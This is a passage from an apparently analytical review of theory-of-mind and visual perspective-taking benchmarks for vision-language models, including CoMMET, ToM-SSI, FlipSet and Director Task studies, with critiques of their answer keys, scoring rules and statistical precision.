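Li and colleagues, who made GridToM, objected that a viewer can't tell from an MMToM-QA video whether the person noticed a plate. MMToM-QA came out more than a year before this objection, but its appendix gives a rule that the simulated person sees every object in the room that isn't in a closed container. The answer key is therefore consistent about what the person saw.

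This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a viewer who doesn't know the rule still has to guess. That matters little for the belief questions, which are about the contents of containers the person hasn't checked and so hardly depend on whether the person noticed something in plain view. It matters more for some of the goal questions. In one, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table, and the solver should conclude that she doesn't want it, which wouldn't follow if she had overlooked it. People scored 90.0% on this type of question with text and video but only 58.5% with video alone, although part of the drop must come from not knowing what was in the closed containers.

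Jin and colleagues also made a smaller set of 120 questions from videos in which the character was controlled by real people, who can overlook things. BIP-ALM scored 77.0% on these, almost the same as on the main test. This is mild evidence that the simulated people's perfect attention doesn't distort the results much.

EgoToM avoids most of this problem because its videos come from a head-mounted camera and show roughly what the wearer sees. But this also makes the test easier to pass without theory of mind, since a model that makes the egocentric error of treating its own information as the wearer's would often give the right answer.

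*ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) takes the opposite approach and sets explicit rules for what characters can perceive. It uses still images of a grid with up to four characters, who move around and talk. Each starts out knowing some of four pieces of information, such as the ingredients of a dish. The text describes who knows what and what happens, and the image shows where everyone is standing. Characters can hear each other only from one or two steps away, counting horizontally and vertically.

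Suppose Ana knows about the bread and salad, and a cook next to her mentions tomato. Ben knows about the bread, tomato and meat, and Carl about the bread and meat. There are three linked questions:

- **Percept.** Did Ana learn what the other cook said? She did, because she was close enough.
- **Belief.** What does she think she is still missing? The meat.
- **Intention.** Whom will she approach next? The rule is that she chooses the person with whom she can exchange the most. With Ben she could learn one thing and share one, a total of two. With Carl she could learn one and share two, a total of three, so she goes to Carl.

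If Ana hadn't heard about the tomato, Ben would score three and Carl would score two. A model that gets the first question wrong will therefore tend to get the last one wrong too.

Bortoletto and colleagues counted an item as passed only if all three answers were right. Humans passed 73–85% of items, depending on the task, while the 15 models tested mostly scored below 30%. GPT-4o did better when a map made of text characters replaced the image, especially on the percept questions. The map contained the same information, so GPT-4o was losing points by misreading the image. The small model Qwen2-VL 7B did better with the image.

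This joint score is demanding, but it has no equivalent of a true-belief control. As Bortoletto and colleagues describe the five tasks, the characters in the percept question are always close enough to communicate. A model could assume this every time and answer the question correctly without using the grid. Matched versions with the listener out of range would reveal whether it does.

Two of the tasks give the model information that a character lacks. The text states exactly what one character said, but the question is about another character, who was too far away to hear it. The model has to answer with what she could reasonably guess. She is uninformed rather than mistaken, so these are still not false-belief tests, but a model that answers as if she had heard the remark will often be wrong.

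### The systems with the highest scores

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) seems to report the highest published scores on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. Its system, PIP-ToM, scored 95.5% on MMToM-QA and 94.6% on MuMA-ToM when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, slightly above the human averages of 93.0% and 93.5%. Those averages come from samples of only 120 and 90 questions.

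PIP-ToM isn't a vision-language model answering from the video. It starts from a timeline of events that other software has reconstructed from the video and text, and then works in three steps:

1. It makes a separate record for each person of what they saw, did, said and heard.
2. It treats each answer option as a claim and picks out the entries that bear on it. If Kevin hears that a magazine is in the cabinet, his record says only that somebody told him so. A cabinet he has never opened counts as unknown, not as empty.
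3. It raises or lowers the scores of the options accordingly, within a Bayesian calculation like those in BIP-ALM and LIMP.

The designers built the update rule from the Sally-Anne table into the system as the first step, so a high score doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would follow the rule on its own.

The scores of the models on their own are more informative about the models:

| System | MMToM-QA beliefs | MMToM-QA goals | MuMA-ToM overall |
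|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7% | 32.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0% | 49.7% | 85.5% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7% | 90.3% | 92.6% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 91.3% | 94.6% |

GPT-5.4 alone matched people on beliefs but scored no better than guessing on goals. This is odd if it was reasoning as in the Charles example, since the same knowledge of how people act should help with both. It may have used something like the simple rule about opened and passed containers, which answers all of the belief questions and none of the goal questions. Or it may have been able to infer goals in general but consistently misread one or two types of question. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, got only 1.3% right when a person had opened a container and closed it again, but 85.3% with PIP-ToM's help.

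An experiment by Liao and colleagues also suggests that the belief questions hardly test whether a model tracks what a person has seen. They removed the separate records from the GPT-4o version of PIP-ToM, so it used the full timeline for everyone. Its score on MMToM-QA's goal questions fell from 90.3% to 76.0%, but its score on the belief questions fell only from 99.7% to 97.7%.

PIP-ToM's success doesn't depend on handling pictures either. PDDL-Mind, a rival system that turns a written story into a formal record of states and actions, scored about 88% on both tests with text-only input. EgoToM and ToM-SSI have no such system to compare. Their published scores come from models from 2024 and 2025, and models from late 2026 may well do better.

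Liao and colleagues added a test that uses written timelines and is much closer to Sally-Anne. In each of 50 stories, a character sees an object in one place, and the object then moves to one of two others. The character either sees the move or misses it, so each story has four versions. GPT-4o on its own always identified the object's real location, but it identified the character's belief correctly in all four versions of only 6% of the stories. PIP-ToM did so in 96%. Without the separate records, PIP-ToM was right every time the character saw the move but only 22% of the time when the character missed it. Whenever it was wrong about a missed move, it answered with the object's real location.

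This is good evidence that keeping a separate record for each character stops the model from answering from its own knowledge. But the timelines came with information about who had access to each event, so PIP-ToM didn't have to work that out from a scene.

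## Picture stories and second-order belief: CoMMET and a spatial test

The stories that Liao and colleagues added stop at first-order belief, as do most tests that use pictures or video. GridToM is an exception, and two more tests from 2026 include questions that their designers call second-order. One is CoMMET, which uses illustrated stories about everyday life. The other, by Yajing Zhou and Xiangyu Kong, uses video from cameras that people wore at home.

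### From a children's booklet to CoMMET

CoMMET is based on a story booklet for children that Sotomayor-Enriquez, Gweon and colleagues (2023) describe in *Open dataset of theory of mind reasoning in early to middle childhood*. An experimenter tells the child an illustrated story about a classroom at snack time. Diana puts her snack in a drawer, and someone moves it to a desk while she is away. The child says where Diana will look. Whatever the child answers, the experimenter then shows Diana looking in the drawer and asks why.

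The dataset covers 321 children aged three to twelve, who took one or both versions of the test. Only the second version has second-order questions, which its designers consider among the harder ones. Three- and four-year-olds took a shortened version without the most difficult questions.

CoMMET has 591 stories in this style, about emotions, desires, beliefs, lies, sarcasm and blame. The model gives open-ended answers, and after some of them it gets feedback that continues the story. For instance, if it wrongly predicts which hat a father will buy, it is told that he is buying the striped one and asked to explain why. A story counts as correct only if every answer is correct.

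Like Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring, this rule makes guessing almost useless but gives low scores to models that get most answers right. Researchers usually score the children's booklet question by question, so we can't compare CoMMET scores directly with children's.

### The toy-shop story

In one second-order story, a boy changes his mind about which toy he wants, but his mother doesn't hear him say so. He ends up with a robot, which surprises him. To follow the story, a solver has to keep three things apart:

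| What the solver has to work out | What it requires | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which toy the boy wants now | No belief, only his desire | His new choice |
| Which toy his mother thinks he wants | First-order belief | His old choice |
| Which toy he thinks she thinks he wants | Second-order belief | His new choice |

The story has five questions, and most models go wrong on the last, which asks why the boy is surprised. The full explanation involves a second-order belief. The boy thought his mother knew about his new choice, so he expected her to buy it.

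The most common mistake is to answer that the boy believed his mother *didn't* know he had changed his mind. She didn't know, but the boy wasn't aware of that. The model makes an egocentric error by attributing to him knowledge that only the reader has. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3.0 models all made this mistake.

A correct answer is less informative than this error. The first and third rows of the table have the same answer, so the story breaks the checklist rule that second-order belief should have its own answer. A solver could say that the boy wanted one toy and was surprised to get another, without thinking about his mother. That answer would probably pass the grading rule, which requires the solver to say that he didn't expect the robot and not to claim that he knew his mother hadn't heard him.

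Asking directly what the boy thinks his mother heard would help. So would a matched story in which he sees that she missed his remark, because he would then expect his old choice even though he wants the new one.

### What 21 stories can show

In most of the stories, the text contains everything the model needs and the picture only illustrates it. Claude Opus 4.7 gets 98% of the belief stories in this group right, and GPT-5.4 gets 96%. Some of these stories are fairly easy because they state the belief outright. In one type, an object is in one of two places and the model guesses which. The story then states that a child thinks the object isn't in the place it guessed, and the model has to say where the child will look.

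Scores on the second-order belief-desire stories are much lower. The smallest number of stories that could produce the reported percentages is 21, which gives these results:

| Model | Pictures shown | Stories correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 12 of 21 | 57% | 37–76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 6 of 21 | 29% | 14–50% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 10 of 21 | 48% | 28–68% |
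| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 12 of 21 | 57% | 37–76% |

The intervals in the last column use Wilson's method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends, among others, for small tests. The usual formula assumes a large sample and tends to give intervals that are too narrow. If a model gets every story right or every story wrong, the formula gives an interval of zero width. For a model that got all 21 stories right, Wilson's method would give 85–100%. The paper also argues that each part of a large test needs its own interval, so the other 570 stories in CoMMET don't make the second-order scores any more precise.

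Opus 4.7 scored half as high with the pictures as without them. The pictures may well have caused the drop, but these results don't establish it. Since the stories were the same both times, the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If six answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a split that one-sided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If eight went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, it would be about 11%. GPT-5.4's score moved the other way, and with many models and story types to compare, a few large differences will turn up by chance.

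They also don't show which of the two models is better at second-order belief. Without pictures, the two models' scores differ by two stories. A tester would need more than 400 stories to reliably detect a true difference of that size if each model had its own set, though fewer if both answered the same ones.

The gap between the belief stories and the second-order stories is much too large to be chance. Having more questions per story can't explain the gap on its own, because a model that gets 98% of three-question stories right would still get about 97% of five-question stories right if the questions were equally hard. But the second-order stories have a more complicated plot and end with an explanation that is easy to get wrong, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of second-order belief alone.

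Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the 21 stories as independent. If many of them follow the toy-shop plot with different toys and names, a model that gets the plot wrong will fail them together. The score would then mostly measure how the model handles one scenario.

### Why did adults score only 25%?

The human comparison group got 25% right on these stories, worse than the models did without pictures. The group was eight unpaid volunteers who took the test anonymously online. There were eight questionnaires of 36 stories each, half with pictures throughout and half with pictures only where the text was incomplete.

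Each questionnaire had two stories of every type that can be answered from the text. The second-order stories were therefore attempted 16 times, eight of them with pictures, so 25% means either four out of 16 (interval 10–50%) or two out of eight (7–59%). An adult who got 76% of the individual questions right would also get all five right in only about 25% of five-question stories.

The volunteers' answers suggest that many of their mistakes had little to do with theory of mind. Some people overlooked a detail, some read too much into a question, and some gave explanations too short to earn credit. One volunteer got the fourth toy-shop question wrong by replying that the mother had meant to buy a red race car but it was sold out, and that it was unclear whether she had bought a robot or nothing.

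People also tend not to spell out nested beliefs. None of the participants in Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan's study explained a correct answer by saying that the mother didn't know what Peter knew. CoMMET describes its adult scores as a reference point, not an upper limit, which seems right. Outscoring these adults doesn't show that models have surpassed people at second-order belief.

### Who wrote the stories, and who graded them

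A language model wrote CoMMET's stories. This makes it easy to produce hundreds more, but they may follow patterns that other language models have already learned. The pictures were a bigger problem. A check found errors in 567 of them, of which 43% had stray text, 24% had something in the wrong place, and 8% gave away the answer. The designers acknowledge that some images still need work, so when a model does worse with the pictures, a faulty image may be the reason.

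A language model also graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades. To choose the grader, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mark the same answers from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each pair of graders agreed on about 97% of the answers to the stories with complete text. The researchers then reviewed 89 "why" questions on which the graders disagreed. Gemini matched the human verdict on 73 of these, GPT-5.4 on 49 and Opus 4.7 on 26.

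So the choice of grader makes little difference to most scores, but it could matter for the second-order stories, which usually depend on the answer to a "why" question. With 21 stories, changing one verdict can move a model's score by about five percentage points.

Grading explanations is hard with children too. Many children say that Diana looks in the drawer "because that's where she put it". Sotomayor-Enriquez and colleagues count this answer as correct but point out that it doesn't mention what Diana thinks. Children can also use a word like "thinks" without fully understanding it.

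### The stories that need the picture

CoMMET tests vision only in a smaller group of its stories, where the text leaves out something that the model must learn from the picture.

One of these stories is a good visual test of first-order false belief. There are three cookies in a kitchen: a small one on the counter, a medium one on the table and a large one on a shelf. Marie tells her father she wants the big cookie. The picture shows that he can't see the large one from where he stands, so he wrongly believes the medium one is the biggest and packs it.

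Most models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2, answered that the father would pack the large cookie. When told that he had packed the medium one, these two gave the explanation that the large one might be too big for a snack. That explanation ignores what he can see, though it is a reasonable guess about a parent. Llama 4 Maverick gave the right answer but justified it with an instruction from Marie's mother that isn't in the story. If the test had covered only which cookie the father packs, Llama's answer would have looked like a success.

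A model may answer wrongly either because it hasn't detected that the shelf is out of the father's sight, or because it has detected this but fails to use it. Asking the model whether he can see the large cookie would distinguish between these causes.

GPT-4o's mistakes also show how much harder the picture-dependent stories were. In one experiment, it gave 37 wrong answers that were followed by feedback in these stories, compared with seven in the stories with complete text, even though the picture-dependent set has only about half as many questions (685 against 1,291). However, the picture-dependent set also contains different types of story, so some of the extra errors may not come from misreading images.

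Feedback didn't reliably lead GPT-4o to answer the next question correctly. When the feedback revealed what happened in the story, the model got the next question right after 17 of those 37 mistakes. When the feedback said only that the answer was wrong, it did so after 23 of 36. The numbers are too small to be sure that the shorter feedback is better. One possible reason for the difference is that revealing what the father did may prompt the model to make up a motive for it, while saying only that the answer was wrong may prompt it to return to the story.

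The designers also ran the original 39 booklet tasks, of which 11 depend on the picture:

| Model | 28 tasks with complete text, pictures shown | 11 tasks that need the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71% | 45% |

All eight models tested did worse on the 11 tasks that need the picture. A score of 45% is five of the 11 tasks, with an interval of 21–72%, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The drop is more convincing because it appears in every model, although these tasks may also be harder in other ways.

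We can learn much more from these results about visual perspective and first-order belief than about second-order belief. CoMMET's second-order scores come from stories that a model can follow without looking at the pictures, so they are mainly evidence about how the model understands text.

### Where does B think A is?

In *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, Zhou and Kong (2026) set a task that can't be done from a written story. Person A wears a camera, and person B is nearby. From A's video and sound, the model has to identify where B thinks A is, for example to B's front-left or back-right.

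The recordings and the answer key come from *SAVVY* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a test of spatial reasoning that uses everyday scenes recorded with glasses containing a camera and seven microphones. The original question, which Zhou and Kong reversed, was where B is from A's point of view, with three options in simpler scenes and four in others. People got 93.5% of the original questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 75.2%.

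Their method splits the work between two models:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro watches the video and notes where B is, whether B is visible, and which side of B's head is facing the camera.
2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, combines these notes with data on A's movements and, in some versions, the sound. It then answers the question about B's belief.

For comparison, they had Gemini answer directly from the recordings:

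| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini alone, questions from A's viewpoint | 34.4% |
| Gemini alone, questions from a third viewpoint | 24.4% |
| Two stages, least accurate version | 48.5% |
| Two stages, most accurate version | 50.7% |

Guessing would score 25% with four options and 33% with three, so Gemini alone did little or no better than chance. The paper's abstract gives the baseline as 42%, which matches neither baseline in its results. The table's figures are safer to use, since the 16.3-point improvement that Zhou and Kong report is the difference between 50.7% and 34.4%.

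The two-stage scores are consistent with a set of 454 questions. With that many questions, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 46–55% for the best version and 30–39% for the first baseline, so the improvement is real. The best and worst two-stage versions would differ by only ten correct answers.

Accuracy rose most, from 21.2% to 47.7%, when neither person could see the other. Zhou and Kong attribute much of the method's success in such cases to sound. In their own comparison, however, adding sound raised accuracy by only 0.8 points when neither person could see the other and by 1.4 points when only A could see B. It lowered accuracy slightly when both could see each other. These changes are too small to show that sound helped much.

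It isn't clear that the second stage helped either. Using video without sound, the first stage correctly identified which side of B was facing the camera 59.7% of the time. In the worked examples, that side is also the correct answer to the final question, because if A sees the left side of B's face, A is to B's front-left. If both scores cover the same questions, Zhou and Kong would have scored higher by submitting the first stage's answer unchanged.

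### Belief or geometry?

"Where does B think A is?" is about one person's belief about a location, so it is a first-order question, like the Sally-Anne question. Zhou and Kong call it second-order because they also count A's thinking about B as a level.

More importantly, B is never mistaken in the answer key. The glasses recorded where people were and which way they faced, but nobody recorded what B believed. The answer marked correct is therefore A's actual direction from B, even when B couldn't see A and might have misjudged where a sound came from.

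This makes the task a matter of geometry. Let *p* be B's position as seen from A, and let θ be the angle between the directions the two people are facing. A's position from B's point of view is then

*R*(−θ) · (−*p*)

The minus sign before *p* reverses the direction from A to B, and *R*(−θ) rotates the result into B's frame of reference. Suppose B is two metres straight ahead of A and is facing 45 degrees to the left of the way A is facing. The formula places A 1.4 metres to B's left and 1.4 metres behind, so the answer is back-left. The calculation doesn't use anything that B saw, heard or remembers, so it would work just as well for an object that has a front and a back but no beliefs, such as a chair.

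The second model's instructions make this explicit. When B is clearly visible, the model should give, as B's belief, the side of B that A can see. When B is hidden, it should reason more, but the aim is still to recover A's true position.

Results from the original *SAVVY* questions suggest that Gemini has difficulty changing viewpoint even when no one's mind is involved. Some of those questions ask where a sound comes from, from the viewpoint of an imaginary robot standing by one piece of furniture and facing another. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 31.7% of these right, which is about chance, while people got 94.0%. A model that struggles this much to take another viewpoint would fail Zhou and Kong's test even if it understood belief perfectly.

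Their theory does include a role for belief. They propose that the solver should work out whether A is within B's field of view and, if not, base B's estimate on sound and movement. Testing this would require recordings in which B's estimate is wrong. For example, B could see A by the door and then turn away before A walks silently to the window. B should still think A is by the door. In the matched control, B would watch A walk to the window.

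That would be a change-of-location task with A in place of the marble. To make it second-order, B could secretly watch in a mirror as A moves. A would then think B still believes A is by the door, and the question would be where A thinks B thinks A is.

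## Seeing what another person sees, and acting on it

In CoMMET's cookie story, a model has to work out that the father can't see the shelf to say which cookie he thinks is biggest. If the model were helping him pack, it would also have to act on this, perhaps by telling him about the larger cookie. Researchers have tested both abilities separately from false belief. Some of the failures they found are real weaknesses in the models, but others come from the test's design or the question's wording.

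### Whether someone can see a thing, and how it looks to them

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking. Level 1 is judging whether another person can see something. Level 2 is judging how it looks to them, for example that a 6 painted on the floor looks like a 9 to someone standing opposite. *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (Leonard, Woodard and Murray, 2024) reports that children have level 1 by about age two, while level 2 typically develops between six and ten. It also describes an experiment by Andrew Surtees and colleagues in which people took longer to answer level-2 questions the larger the angle between the other person's viewpoint and their own. Level-1 questions took the same time at every angle. This suggests that people solve level-2 problems by imagining a rotation and level-1 problems in some simpler way.

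The Sally-Anne test requires only level-1 perspective-taking, because the answer depends on whether Sally saw the marble move. A model could fail every level-2 test and still have the perspective-taking that most first-order false-belief items require. Level 2 matters when the belief is about left and right or about how something looks, as in Zhou and Kong's questions about where B thinks A is.

Models from 2024 and 2025 were fairly good at level 1 but not reliable. When Leonard and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a cube was in front of or behind a figure, the model was almost perfect at six of eight viewing angles. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of a room from above and asked whether the person in it could see a symbol on the floor. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 98–99% of the time when the person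 faced roughly the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, but only 81–83% of the time at angles in between. GPT-4o scored 67–78%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had added an arrow to show which way the person was facing, because the models had struggled to tell in a pilot.

### Which way is she looking?

In GridToM, a triangle sees everything when its door is open. In a video of real people, Sally might be in the room but looking at her phone when Anne moves the marble, so a model has to judge what Sally saw from where her head and eyes are pointing.

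Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?*, took 900 photos of a person sitting at a table with two to four objects on it. They asked 111 vision-language models which object the person was looking at, with the objects listed as options. Guessing would score about 42%, and 94 of the models did no better. The 65 human participants averaged 91%. That average leaves out 13 people who got at least one of seven easy photos wrong and one who scored far below everybody else, so it describes people who were paying attention.

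The prompts may have made the models look somewhat worse than they were, because the instructions required a letter straight away and allowed a model to guess at random if it couldn't determine the answer. But even strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered only about half the questions correctly.

The researchers then showed each photo ten more times to five of the best models. All five did worse when there were more objects, and four did worse when the objects were closer together, so they were using some information from the image. People also did worse when the photo showed the person from the side, where the eyes are harder to read, but the researchers found no such effect in the models. They suggest that the models rely on the direction of the head and ignore the eyes. That fits the results, but the study was too small to rule out an effect of viewing angle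 on the models.

Newer models are better at this. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes on VLM*, asked models to mark the point in a picture that a person was looking at, and measured how far the predicted line of sight was from the true one. The average error was 16.4° for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.4° for GPT-5.4, compared with 11.0° for a specialised gaze model. One metre from the person's face, these errors would put the line of sight about 29 cm off for Gemini and 41 cm for GPT-5.4. This accuracy is often enough to tell whether Sally is looking at the table or out of the window, but not whether she is looking at the basket or at a box right next to it.

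Extra training on examples of gaze cut the average error of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, from 29.9° to 14.2°. That is below Gemini's error, so general-purpose models can probably improve without a new design. They were already close to the specialised model at judging whether two people are looking at each other. This skill is useful in second-order stories, where the answer can depend on whether Anne notices Sally watching her.

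### The monkey behind the card

FlipSet is a level-2 test from *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each picture shows a card with a few letters or digits on it and a toy monkey on the far side. The model has to choose what the monkey sees from four options. If the card shows "81", the answer marked correct is "18".

The 103 models tested, all publicly available, averaged 9.0%, where guessing would give 25%. In 75.9% of their answers they made the egocentric error of repeating the text as the camera sees it. The researchers gave 24 of the models two further tasks to find out why:

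| Task | Average score of the 24 models |
|---|---|
| Recognising that the monkey's view differs from the camera's | 90.4% |
| Rotating the text, with no monkey involved | 26.1% |
| Saying what the monkey sees | 10.3% |

They concluded that the models have the two abilities the task needs but can't combine them.

There is a problem with the answer key, however. The answers marked correct are the text turned upside down, which is what the monkey would see if the card lay flat between it and the camera. But the paper describes the card as standing upright, with the monkey facing its back. From there, the monkey would see a blank sheet or, if the print showed through, a mirror image:

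| Text on the card | Card lying flat, seen from the far side | Upright card with the print showing through | FlipSet's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 18 | 18, with the 1 reversed | 18 |
| q | b | p | b |
| nod | pou | bon | pou |

The problem is visible in the "q" example but not in the "81" example, where both views give nearly the same answer. DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat reasoned that the "q" would look like a "p" from the other side. The researchers marked this wrong, although it is correct for an upright card with the print showing through.

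FlipSet's 9% therefore doesn't fairly measure how well models take another viewpoint. The egocentric answers are more informative, since the monkey wouldn't see "81" in either case. But if the monkey would see a blank sheet, none of the options is right, and a model might reasonably choose what is printed on the card.

The claim that models can't combine the two abilities is weak even without this problem. A score of 26.1% on rotation is barely above guessing, so most of the models never showed they could rotate text. The monkey is also behind the card in every picture, so if the right answer to the question about differing views was always the same, a model could score well by always giving it. The best evidence for the claim comes from a few stronger models such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 100% on differing views, 50.5% on rotation and 33.9% on the full task. But a model that can rotate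 text when told to would be right not to rotate it for a monkey sitting behind an upright card.

Prunty and colleagues provide better evidence of a level-2 weakness, because their symbols lie flat on the floor, so rotating them gives the correct answer. When they asked which number or letter the person saw, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 82% when the person's viewpoint was close to the viewer's to 7% when it was nearly opposite. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 45% when the viewpoints were close and 57% when they were nearly opposite, but only about 30% at the angles in between. Prunty and colleagues suggest that reasoning models use a rule such as "if the person is facing me, a 6 becomes a 9", which works only when the two viewpoints are opposite. Leonard and colleagues had similarly found that step-by-step instructions helped GPT-4o tell left from right for a figure facing the camera,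 but not for one at an intermediate angle.

### The Director Task

A model may correctly work out what someone can see but fail to use that information when it acts. This matters for anyone who wants to use the model as an assistant. Some researchers also argue that predicting behaviour without being able to use the prediction isn't theory of mind.

The standard test of this in people is the Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000. A participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and some slots have backs that block the director's view. The director asks for "the small candle". The smallest candle is in a blocked slot, so the participant should ignore it and take the smallest one that both of them can see. The director is uninformed rather than mistaken, but as in the Sally-Anne test, the participant has to set aside something the other person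 doesn't know.

Adults also make mistakes on this task. The nine-model study by Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the gaze study) cites an experiment in which adults reached 24% of the time for an object that only they could see, and children of about six did so 52% of the time.

In their version for models, three coloured blocks stand on a table, and a partition hides one of them from the director. If the largest block is hidden and the director says "move the largest block to the right", the correct choice is the larger of the two blocks that the director can see. Each model saw 12 scenes and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Separate prompts asked which blocks the director could see, which block to move, or both in that order.

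| Model | Reported correctly what the director sees | Moved the right block | Moved the right block when first asked what the director sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 of 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
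| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 71% | 12% | 59% |

The models seem to know what the director sees but fail to use it. The 12% average comes mostly from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which gave 12 of the 13 correct answers across all models, while seven models gave none.

The models understood the instruction. When the researchers removed the partition, or moved the director to the model's side of the table, the largest block in the model's view became the right answer. All seven models that took these controls got at least 11 of 12 right. Six of the seven were behaving like a solver that always picks the largest or smallest block it can see, whoever is asking. If we paired each scene with its version without the partition, as we pair false-belief items with true-belief controls, none of those six would get both scenes right in more than one pair in 12.

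### When asking makes things worse

Asking about the director's view first raised the score from 12% to 59%, so the question seemed to help models use information they already had. Two months later, a team that included three of the same researchers found the opposite.

In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 160 scenes with three or four numbered blocks, and the partition always hid the largest one. The models could reason before answering and saw each scene five times with each prompt, giving 800 replies per prompt. Two of the prompts were identical except that one also asked which blocks the director could see. The table shows how often each model chose the hidden block when told to "move the largest block".

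| Model | Not asked about the director's view | Asked about it | Asked, and told what the director knows and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
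| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | Not tested |

The extra question made all six GPT models choose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though they usually answered it correctly. GPT-5.6 Terra chose the right block 91% of the time without the question and 6% of the time with it. If the researchers had used only the prompt with the question, they would have concluded that Terra knows what the director sees but almost never uses that knowledge.

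They tried several other changes to find out why. Asking how many blocks were on the table had little or no such effect, so answering a question first wasn't enough to explain the result. Telling four of the models which blocks the director could see, instead of asking them, led to far fewer hidden-block choices. When three GPT models had to say which block the director *meant*, the extra question raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points.

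Guo and colleagues think the question changes how a model reads the request. They compare it to surveys in which people answer a question about their relationship and then one about their whole life. When the two questions come as a pair, people tend to leave the relationship out of the second answer, as if they had already covered it. Similarly, a model that has answered a question about the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view.

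Qwen's written reasoning supports this. With the extra question, Qwen chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of those cases its reasoning treated the block as one the director couldn't see. Without the question, it chose the hidden block 199 times, and in 114 of those cases its reasoning wrongly treated the block as visible to the director. So most errors without the question came from misjudging the director's view, while most errors with it came from ignoring that view when choosing a block. Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, and the GPT models returned none. But the GPT models chose the hidden block less often when asked which number the director *wants* moved, which fits the same explanation.

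Choosing the hidden block may not be a mistake here. In the human version, the procedure makes clear that only objects both people can see are part of the game. The basic prompt for the models did not include this rule. The model was told to move the largest block and did so, and a real director might have known about the hidden block from earlier.

When Guo and colleagues added a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and so can't be referring to them, fewer than 1% of replies combined a correct report with a hidden-block choice. That sentence gives away much of the solution, so following it doesn't show that a model would have worked it out alone. A shorter version is more informative because it said only that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks, so the model still had to infer what the director meant. With it, these mismatches fell below 1%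 on four of the six GPT models, to 6% on GPT-6 Luna and to 16% on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Even with the full sentence, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the right block only 53% of the time. In most of its errors, it chose the visible block with the largest *number* painted on it, a mistake that had nothing to do with perspective.

GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies when asked about the director's view. The researchers never ran it without that question, so we can't say whether asking helped. But asking can't have raised its rate of hidden-block choices by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

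### Does a model know but fail to use?

Both studies tested GPT-5.5, but their results were similar only when they first asked the model about the director's view. With that question, it moved the right block 83% of the time in the earlier study and 80% in the later one. Without the question, it did so 0% of the time in the earlier study and 93% in the later one.

Guo and colleagues point out that the scenes, labels and wording all differed, and leave the cause open. The most likely explanation is probably that only the models in the later study could reason before answering. A model that has to answer immediately may not work out the director's view unless the extra question prompts it to. A model that can reason may work it out anyway, so the question adds nothing useful but can still change how the model reads the request. Running GPT-5.5 on the later prompts with its reasoning turned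 off would test this.

If that is right, "knows but does not use" is a poor description of most of these failures. In the earlier study, the model reported the director's view in one conversation and chose a block in another. The correct report shows that it could work out the view, but it may not have done so when it chose. In the later study, the model had worked out the view but may have been answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. Even GPT-5.4, which moved the wrong block every time in the earlier study, doesn't clearly fit the description, because it got the director's view right in only 3 of 12 scenes when it had to answer both questions together. Claude Opus 4.7 fits better, with 8 correct reports and only 2 correct moves.

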